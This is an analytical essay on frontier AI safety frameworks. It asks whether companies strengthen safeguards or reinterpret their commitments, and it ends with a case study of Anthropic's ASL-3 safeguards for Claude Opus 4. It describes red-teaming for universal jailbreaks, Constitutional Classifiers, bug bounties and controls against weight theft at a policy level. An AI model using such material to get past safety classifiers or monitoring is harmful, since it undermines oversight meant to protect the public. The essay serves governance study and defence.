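# Pre-committed mitigation plans in frontier AI safety frameworks: do companies strengthen their safeguards or declare them adequate?

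## Thresholds, planned safeguards and the decision that they are enough

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The RSP's examples of catastrophic harm were thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023).

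The design owed much to ARC Evals, a research group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published a week after Anthropic's policy, lists five components that such a policy needs: limits on the capabilities a developer can safely handle, protections, evaluations that catch early warning signs, a response if a model goes past the limits, and accountability, which covers changes to the policy as well as compliance with it.

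Other companies adopted similar policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

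### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks are built around an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels.

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory tools and complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without a human. Google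 DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

Companies cannot directly observe that a model has crossed such a threshold, so they run tests, called evaluations, and set a warning level below the level that concerns them. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvement in technique. It planned to set the warning level about sixfold below the level of concern, so that a model that narrowly missed the warning level at one test would still be short of the dangerous level after growing fourfold by the next. Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer in 2024, saying that the science of evaluation could not support such a precise figure. OpenAI treats test results as one input to what it calls a holistic judgment.

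The safeguards a company plans for a threshold are of two kinds. Security measures protect a model's weights, its numerical parameters, because anyone who steals them can remove the model's safety training. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model. They include training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering questions and answers, monitoring accounts, and giving access only to vetted customers. A company that names its safeguards before a model reaches the threshold has a pre-committed mitigation plan. Anthropic's most important set, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), protects against misuse and theft of models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

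Testing the safeguards is separate from testing the model. When Anthropic tests whether a model has dangerous knowledge, refusals get in the way, so the testers try to work around them. When it tests the safeguards, it leaves every filter and refusal on and has experts try to get past them, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a safeguard, and chooses how to measure that safeguard's effectiveness and what score it must reach. The results go into a Safeguards Report. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting.

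The adequacy decision is the judgement, based on this evidence, that the safeguards satisfy the plan or that the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the decision is now tied to a Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall risk from its models, issued every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final determination to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name.

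The company normally writes the rule, runs the test and judges the result. Outsiders are involved at the company's discretion or in narrow circumstances. OpenAI will have third parties attack its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants it and if good testers are available. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report whenever the Trust asks for one. It must also obtain one when the report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of that version's changes but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

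If the safeguards fall short, the usual consequence is a halt to deployment or development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. A company that halts deployment withholds a finished model from customers but can still use it internally. Halting development means not making the model more capable until its safeguards are sufficient.

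All twelve companies also reserve the right to amend their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year. Amendments are routine. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind published four between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

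### Measures, outcomes and promises to decide later

Companies fill in the "then" half of an if-then commitment in very different ways, and the RSP of 2023 has a specimen of each.

Some of Anthropic's promises name a specific measure. The company undertook to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, and to run classifiers (automated filters) that detect attempts at catastrophic misuse. An inspector could verify such a promise quickly, for example by checking whether the logs exist. But a company can keep the promise and gain little safety from it, as it would if its filter missed half of all dangerous requests.

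The same document also requires an outcome, which is that world-class experts attack the deployed system and fail to extract information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject area. The engineers could use any filter so long as the experts failed, which leaves room for better safeguards than anyone had thought of in 2023. This outcome is also much closer to what the public cares about than the choice of filter is. However, someone must decide what "significantly" means when an expert partly succeeds.

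For the next level, ASL-4, Anthropic promised only to develop the plan later. It would define the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them before it trained any ASL-3 model. This was reasonable, since measures written in 2023 for systems that nobody had built would probably have become outdated. But until the deadline arrives, outsiders can hold the company only to the deadline, which the company can also withdraw. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to define each level before building models at the one below, and undertook to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

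A deferred plan is stronger when the company commits to halting development until the plan is complete. For Critical capabilities, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to models at that level. The gap became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's plan is looser, since the company may choose specific mitigations only when a model reaches the level in question, based on the threats at that time.

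Anthropic has moved steadily away from naming specific safeguards. In October 2024 it replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with overall standards and requirements for meeting them. By 2026 it considered a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It also split its policy into what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Some of its own plans are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals against which it grades its progress.

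This flexibility makes it harder to hold a company to its plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of all twelve, found that vague commitments make it difficult to assess whether planned responses are adequate and whether companies have kept their word.

### Five responses to a failed test

A hypothetical company has an unusually clear plan. Before it releases any model that could help novices make biological weapons, experts must test its safeguards for 1,000 hours without finding a general bypass, meaning a single trick that gets the model to answer many kinds of dangerous questions. The company builds a model with this capability, and a tester finds a general bypass after 400 hours.

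The plan includes a number and the failure is clear, unlike in most real cases. The company can still respond in five ways.

1. Strengthen the safeguards. Engineers retrain the filter to catch the trick, and the testers go back to work. If they put in only the remaining 600 hours, the repaired safeguards have survived 600 hours and not 1,000, so a careful plan would state that the clock restarts.
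2. Hold the model back. The company keeps it off the market until the safeguards pass. A partial version of this is to release it only to a few vetted customers.
3. Rewrite the requirement. The 1,000 hours become 300, or the company deletes the number and asks for "robust" safeguards.
4. Judge the requirement met after all. The trick worked on seven kinds of question out of ten, so the company decides that it was not really general. Or it argues that its account monitoring would have caught a real attacker within the hour.
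5. Judge that the model never reached the threshold. A new study with novices finds that the model helps them less than the earlier tests suggested, and the promise about safeguards no longer applies.

Strengthening the safeguards or holding the model back changes what an attacker can do, but rewriting the framework or judging the safeguards afresh does not hinder an attacker who already knows how to get around them. Four of the five responses can still end with the company announcing that it has released its model in accordance with its framework, so only holding the model back looks different from outside.

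Companies' procedures allow for these responses. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards sufficient, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different form of release. In 2023 Anthropic planned to pause training if an alarm went off before its security measures were ready, and to investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind may respond to an alarm by updating the alarm level if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the Critical Capability Level.

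In practice, companies often mix the responses. A company might patch the filter and then declare the requirement met without repeating the test. Its plan can also include an escape clause that lets the company lower its safeguards later, usually because a competitor has weaker ones. Under OpenAI's clause, the company may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, stays more protective than that developer, and finds that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

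Rewriting a requirement can be justified, because the people who draft a plan know less than the people who later carry it out. The figure of 1,000 hours, for example, was presumably a guess. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says in the policy's published history that the longer interval avoids rushed tests of lower quality. That reason is believable, but a company that merely found the old rule inconvenient would give it too, and the text of an amendment alone isn't enough to tell which was the case. Some revisions also strengthen the policy. The 2024 rewrite that relaxed the interval added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, and an amendment of April 2026 gave the Long-Term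 Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews.

A finding that the model never reached the threshold can also be sound. Companies deliberately set warnings to trigger before a model reaches the threshold, so some should turn out to be false alarms.

A company may also have good reasons to judge a requirement met. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can often reuse those it built for earlier models. If a new model is no more dangerous than the last one and the old protections have held up, more engineering would add cost but little safety. Safeguards can also fail a written requirement but still achieve its purpose, which in the hypothetical example is to keep novices from getting help with weapons. For instance, the bypass might take an expert three weeks to set up, while the company closes suspicious accounts on the first day.

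That argument is much more credible if the company made it before testing began. If account monitoring was part of the plan from the start and was switched on during testing, the 400 hours of attacks are evidence about the monitoring as well as the filter. But if the company first mentions monitoring after the filter has failed, nobody has tested the monitoring.

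## Why writing safeguards down was expected to expose shortfalls

When a company publishes the safeguards it plans to have, other people can notice if they are missing. Anyone who wants to launch before the safeguards are in place then has to argue for an exception, in front of colleagues and outsiders who can read the same plan. Without a plan, an employee who wants to delay the launch has to argue that the danger is serious.

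In 2023, METR described an RSP as a developer's commitment to succeed at protective measures, such as better security and filtering, if it wants to keep building more capable models. METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who feared catastrophe, since development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared, and to people who thought that fear premature, since they would lose little if no such capabilities appeared. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and joined Anthropic in 2025, made a similar case for if-then commitments in general. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises it, companies could prepare for catastrophic risks without first agreeing on whether they were imminent, and their voluntary policies could serve as prototypes for regulation.

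In February 2026 Anthropic listed four ways it had hoped its RSP would work. Inside the company, the policy would be a forcing function, a public requirement that made teams build safeguards sooner by making them a condition of launching a model. Competitors would feel pressure to publish similar policies, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would share its evidence with other companies and governments, and more people would come to agree about the risk. By the time models needed safeguards that no single company could provide, governments would see the danger and help.

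A written plan matters most as a forcing function, meaning a way to push the company to build better safeguards, because competitors can copy an empty promise as easily as a serious one, and a government that writes an empty promise into law gains little. The plan can produce better safeguards only if it is specific enough that the company can fail it, somebody notices the failure, and the failure embarrasses or otherwise harms the company. Building the missing safeguards must also be easier for the company than amending the plan or finding a reading under which it has already complied.

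### Plans that a company can fail

In an example of an if-then commitment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer whose model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction would put in place enhanced security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. A company could hardly fail to meet this commitment, because any extra lock enhances security and any filter is a deployment control. By contrast, a single general bypass would show that the safeguards of the hypothetical company with the 1,000-hour test fall short.

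The "if" half has to be just as precise, but Anthropic found its capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

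An unclear threshold gives a company an excuse to wait, but Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its model needed them. The ambiguity was a bigger obstacle to persuading others, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking competitors or a government to act.

### Who would notice

METR expected outsiders to compare and criticise the companies' policies, and it wanted each policy to let people verify that the company was following it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* made such a comparison, scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and documenting revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific, apparently without explanation. But published documents reveal little about practice, and the paper points out that a company with fewer public commitments might even have stronger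 internal processes.

Outsiders can detect some failures much more easily than others. They can find a deleted sentence by comparing two versions of a framework, but a company's decision that a bypass was "not really general" may be recorded only in an internal memo, alongside the test results needed to dispute it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found no external mechanism in current AI governance that steps in when a laboratory's internal safety governance fails.

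Employees are better placed, since some of them ran the tests. Karnofsky thinks most of the RSP's force came from inside Anthropic, where everyone knew the company had publicly declared a goal and its leaders supported it. Anyone who put the goal at risk met resistance from colleagues and perhaps a complaint to management. Anthropic's filters for weapons-related questions needed work from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts the filters would have become as robust without something like the RSP. He is describing his own employer and a policy he worked on, but the mechanism is plausible, and it works even when no outsider is watching.

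### How far reputation enforces a promise

Karnofsky's case for forcing functions relies on companies working hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they have publicly linked to safety. Embarrassment is difficult to measure, but an earlier set of public promises offers some evidence. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to attack their own models to find flaws, protect model weights and label AI-generated content. The White House set no penalties and created no system to monitor compliance, so enforcement depended largely on the companies' consciences and reputations.

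In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. They counted only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

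The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed a year after the first group.

Scores varied widely by topic. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. On the security of model weights, eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds, so the average cannot exceed 20.8%. Some of this silence is defensible, since a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. That reason does not apply to rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which are useless if nobody knows about them. The average for that commitment was still only 34.4%, and half the companies scored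 zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got no credit. Companies also got full credit for testing they would have done anyway, so the study cannot show how much the promises changed behaviour. It does show that companies often make prominent public promises without publishing evidence that they kept them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Reputation may explain part of that gap, since the leading developers attract the most scrutiny, but they may also have had more to report and more staff to report it.

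Safety frameworks could do better than the White House commitments, whose wording was so loose that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the pairs. But keeping to a framework can mean giving up a product launch, and few of the White House commitments risked a sacrifice that large. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, and a company that follows has less reason to be embarrassed.

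### The cheapest response

Suppose the hypothetical company scores the burden of each response to its failed test, counting engineering work, lost sales and trouble with staff. Holding the model back scores 12, and strengthening the safeguards and repeating the tests scores 10. Amending the requirement scores 6, because executives have to draft the change and get the board to approve it. Reinterpreting, which means deciding that the bypass was not really general or that the model never reached the threshold, scores 2. These numbers are invented, but the order is realistic for a company in a hurry.

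If the plan is private, the company will reinterpret it. Suppose instead that the company has published the plan, and a visible retreat would add another 10 in losses from bad press and reduced trust.

| Response | Private plan | Published plan, nobody outside can check | Published plan, outsiders expose a bad judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the safeguards | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hold the model back | 12 | 12 | 12 |
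| Amend the plan | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Reinterpret the plan | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Publishing the plan raises the burden of amending it from 6 to 16, so strengthening the safeguards becomes better than amending the plan. But the burden of reinterpreting the plan is still 2, because outsiders cannot see the evidence behind the company's judgement. Strengthening the safeguards becomes the least burdensome response only when outsiders can check that judgement and publicly contradict it.

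An outside check is rarely certain to expose a bad judgement. If *q* is the probability that it does, reinterpreting costs 2 + 10*q* on average, so strengthening, which costs 10, is the less costly choice only when *q* exceeds 0.8. If exposure costs the company 20, that threshold falls to 0.4. If exposure costs less than 8, reinterpreting costs less than strengthening even when exposure is certain. The check adds little cost for an honest company, because reinterpreting still costs about 2 if the reviewer agrees that the bypass was harmless.

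The table omits two things that favour written plans. Engineers who know the requirement a year ahead can start early, and if half the work is done when the test fails, strengthening might cost 5. Reinterpretation is then no longer the cheapest option once *q* exceeds 0.3. Executives may also care about the danger itself, which would give them a reason to avoid a bad judgement even if nobody finds out.

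Very demanding plans are different. Suppose adequate safeguards would cost a company 100, and holding the model back would cost as much because the delay would last for years. A further loss of 10 for breaking a public promise will not stop the company from amending the plan. While the plan stands, the company is under intense pressure to reinterpret it.

Karnofsky described such pressure at Anthropic in 2026. People generally understood the company's next safety level to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought models could plausibly reach that level within two years, and he saw no way to build the protection in time without pausing development or nearly pausing it. A finding that a model had reached that level could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the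 safeguards would be strong enough, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. He concluded that forcing functions work best when the target is ambitious but achievable.

The governance researcher Jonas Schuett had also argued, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. He recommended internal audit teams to verify compliance. An auditor with access to the test results could detect a bad reinterpretation that outsiders would miss. But the auditor would still work for the company, and could deter bad judgements only if somebody with authority listened.

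### The debate of 2023

When the first RSP appeared, some campaigners wanted developers to stop building more capable models immediately. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, replied that RSPs were "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition for ending it, and that an RSP could contain that condition. He also argued that companies would give up possible profits from future models more readily than profits they were already making, and that once most developers had made such commitments, governments could easily impose them on the rest. For the most dangerous models, he wanted developers to prove that they understood how their systems worked before going further, but he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to test for this.

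Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where much of the debate took place, doubted that Anthropic's policy contained any real condition for stopping. He argued that its security requirements for ASL-3 were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it wanted, regardless of what its models could do, and that the conditions for moving on to ASL-4 did not exist yet. Hubinger answered that Anthropic had promised to complete the checklist before it had an ASL-3 model and would have to pause if it had not finished by then. A prediction market at one point put the chance of a pause lasting at least a month at 35%.

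Hubinger was right that the policy could cause a pause, but whether it did would depend on how fast Anthropic's security team worked, so a well-organised company would never have to pause. If the listed measures were good enough, that would mean the forcing function had succeeded. Habryka feared that they wouldn't be, and that the policy would therefore provide no safeguard. He expected companies to adjust their models until they did well on the chosen tests, and then to keep scaling up systems that only looked safe.

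Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thought Anthropic had nearly produced a responsible policy for deploying models, but not for training them. He called the missing ASL-4 requirements an IOU, but he praised the company for promising to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Mowshowitz also worried that Anthropic's 2023 policy would make it too easy to dismiss an alarm, because it allowed the company to rule that a test had been too cautious. He was especially concerned about other companies copying this rule. But he saw a problem with forbidding such rulings, since he expected people who couldn't cancel a false alarm to try to avoid setting one off.

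Hubinger's argument depended on governments turning voluntary policies into binding rules, and METR had also warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough. By 2026, Anthropic reported that governments had moved slowly and that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Laws requiring companies to publish frameworks, such as California's, were far from the regulation Hubinger had hoped for. He now thought such regulation extremely unlikely and said people should therefore have less confidence in his original argument.

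### What Anthropic had promised

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Karnofsky, who had led the work on the new policy, wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. In his view, a forcing function needs a goal that the company would be embarrassed to miss, but not an ironclad promise. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

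Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He argued that if Anthropic had meant to keep the policy only while its competitors adopted equivalent ones, it could have written that down.

The texts of 2023 and 2024 partly support both Karnofsky and Habryka. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures, but also let Anthropic revise the policy. METR had suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments mentioned delaying models if needed, but also recommended such a clause. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent in their exchanges, but complained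 about what other people at Anthropic had told him. Karnofsky's admission supports that complaint.

Karnofsky disputed that Anthropic could change its policy at will. He had started to push for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. This suggests that a company can't easily amend a published plan. But Anthropic did amend its plan when the alternative was to build safeguards that it thought might be impossible to build alone.

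They also disagreed about how readers should react when a company weakens a promise. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its word if that meant a senseless pause. He still thought that a company should answer for a promise it was always going to break, even if breaking it is right. The forcing function depends on readers taking something like his view. If they forgive every amendment that comes with a good explanation, any company that can write one can amend its promises with little consequence.

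## The safeguards Anthropic promised for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under ASL-3. It had released all its earlier models under the less demanding ASL-2, so this was the first time it had to carry out the plan it had been publishing since 2023. Anthropic built most of the safeguards against misuse that it had said it would build. But seven weeks before the release it withdrew a promise about the next safety level, and eight days before the release it narrowed its promise about theft.

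Anthropic began preparing with its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It judged that model to be safely below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but noticed that it had improved on tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became compulsory and expected to need time to debug them.

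When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. Its policy required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show that the model was well below the threshold. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day as Opus 4.

### What the policy required

For deployment, the RSP required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria. It had to map the likely threats, build several layers of defence, have red-teamers attack them, fix any breach quickly, and monitor the system against evidence it had specified in advance. It also had to set rules for giving trusted users a less restricted model and document how the safeguards would work on other companies' platforms.

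The red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently extract information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. The 2025 policy did not set a number of hours or a pass mark for the red-teaming. Anthropic said a sensible pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor users and how fast it could patch a breach.

For security, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and states that attack many targets indiscriminately. The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic had set a stricter standard in 2023, when it said that even states should be unable to steal the weights without significant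 expense.

The only figure in the security standard that an outsider could use was an expectation that roughly 5–10% of employees would work on security or closely related tasks, and Anthropic reported 5.2%.

If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy allowed Anthropic to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If Anthropic had none, it would have to withdraw the model from customers or, for a security shortfall, delete the weights. It also could not train an equally capable or stronger model until the security standard was in place.

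### Filters against misuse

Making a weapon of this kind is a long process that often goes wrong, and the biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted thought an AI model would mostly help by answering many questions over a long period. Anthropic therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are general bypasses like the one in the 1,000-hour example. It did not try to stop people from obtaining single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

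The main defence was Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of Claude into three groups: prohibited, clearly harmless, and possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons. Anthropic then had a language model write many example questions and answers for each group, and used them to train the classifiers to block the dangerous ones and let the rest through.

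Anthropic supplements the filters with several slower defences. A second monitoring system checks conversations afterwards, so it can use more computing power but can't stop an answer in time. Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. When it learns of a jailbreak, it generates many variations of the attack and retrains a filter on them, a process it expects to take days to weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from some of the filtering.

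This closely matches the non-binding plan Anthropic published in October 2024, which described four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks. All four layers existed seven months later.

At first, however, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds the threshold concerned. For the other three, Anthropic relied on older protections, such as training Claude to refuse. It still concluded that its safeguards were robust to misuse across all four.

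The best-known test of the filters is in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers and others. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model protected by an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. A later version was practical enough for everyday use, refusing an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increasing the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

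Those 3,000 hours are weaker evidence about the filters on Opus 4, because Anthropic had changed the system by then. Before the release, it ran a new bug bounty with the updated filters guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty and other red-teaming found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix. The policy had no pass mark, so they did not count as a failed test. The hypothetical company with the 1,000-hour rule would have had to restart its count of hours.

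*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) described the next generation of filters. They judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A first filter that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. That is a strict test of a successful attack, though, and one that worked on only six questions could still be useful to an attacker. The filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The outsiders who attacked versions of the system included the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI.

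### Did the plan cause the work?

Karnofsky argues that the filters would have been weaker without something like the RSP because so many parts of the company had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve Claude, keep them fast and cheap to run, and adapt those systems each time the filters changed. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get cloud companies that sell access to Claude to run the same filters. These people had different managers and different views of what was dangerous, so the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with their departments to coordinate the work.

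He also says that researchers prioritized inventing the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. After the release, when somebody proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update to its published report on the safeguards.

Karnofsky wrote this while defending a new version of the policy, but earlier documents support him. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack filters that were not yet in public use, and described the filters as part of the protections developed to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. The October 2024 plan had also named real-time classifiers before Anthropic had a model that needed them.

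None of this proves that Anthropic would have done less without a written plan, since any company would want to avoid being linked to a biological attack. Comparing it with its competitors helps a little. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and that their safeguards were much worse. If he was right, commercial caution alone did not produce filters as strong as Anthropic's. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, so having one was not enough. Anthropic's framework was more specific about this risk, and its staff may also have cared more.

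One of Anthropic's later Risk Reports still lists the classifiers, the slower monitoring, the access controls and the bug bounty among its protections for ASL-3 models. Karnofsky is unsure whether the safeguards were worth all the effort, because moderate protection on many topics might have been better than strong protection on a few.

### Protection against theft

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. Many were standard practice at careful companies, such as requiring a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights, allowing only approved software on company laptops, and giving changes to sensitive code extra review. Anthropic had announced most of the important controls in October 2024.

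Anthropic spent much of the effort on a control that was not in that published plan, a limit on how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The weights of a large model are enormous files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is likely to be noticed before finishing. For example, if a model's weights filled two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second (both numbers are invented), copying them would take about 23 days. To set any limit, Anthropic first had to find out what data normally left its systems, and it says that this alone made attacks easier to detect.

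When Claude Opus 4 was released, these limits were still "preliminary". Anthropic expected them to become tight enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into its systems. It was also still working to reduce exceptions to its controls.

Karnofsky considers the security work a mixed success. The RSP led Anthropic to hire more security staff and focus on protecting the model weights, but he worries that duller, more general improvements suffered as a result. He reports that people at Anthropic disagreed about what the standard meant.

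Some of them thought the standard required that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them. Karnofsky thinks this was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met this weaker requirement even without measures like the limits on outbound data. If so, the company's most ambitious security project aimed beyond what the weaker reading required.

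### The footnote of 14 May

Eight days before the release, Anthropic published version 2.2 of the RSP, which settled the question in favour of the reading that was easier to meet. The only insiders the previous version had explicitly excluded from the security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a phrase that suggests very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, whoever they worked for.

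"Sophisticated" here refers to an insider's access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic. Anthropic's new approval system grants temporary access on request, so the employees who can use it are sophisticated insiders. The system still makes theft harder for them, but the standard no longer requires Anthropic to be highly protected against them.

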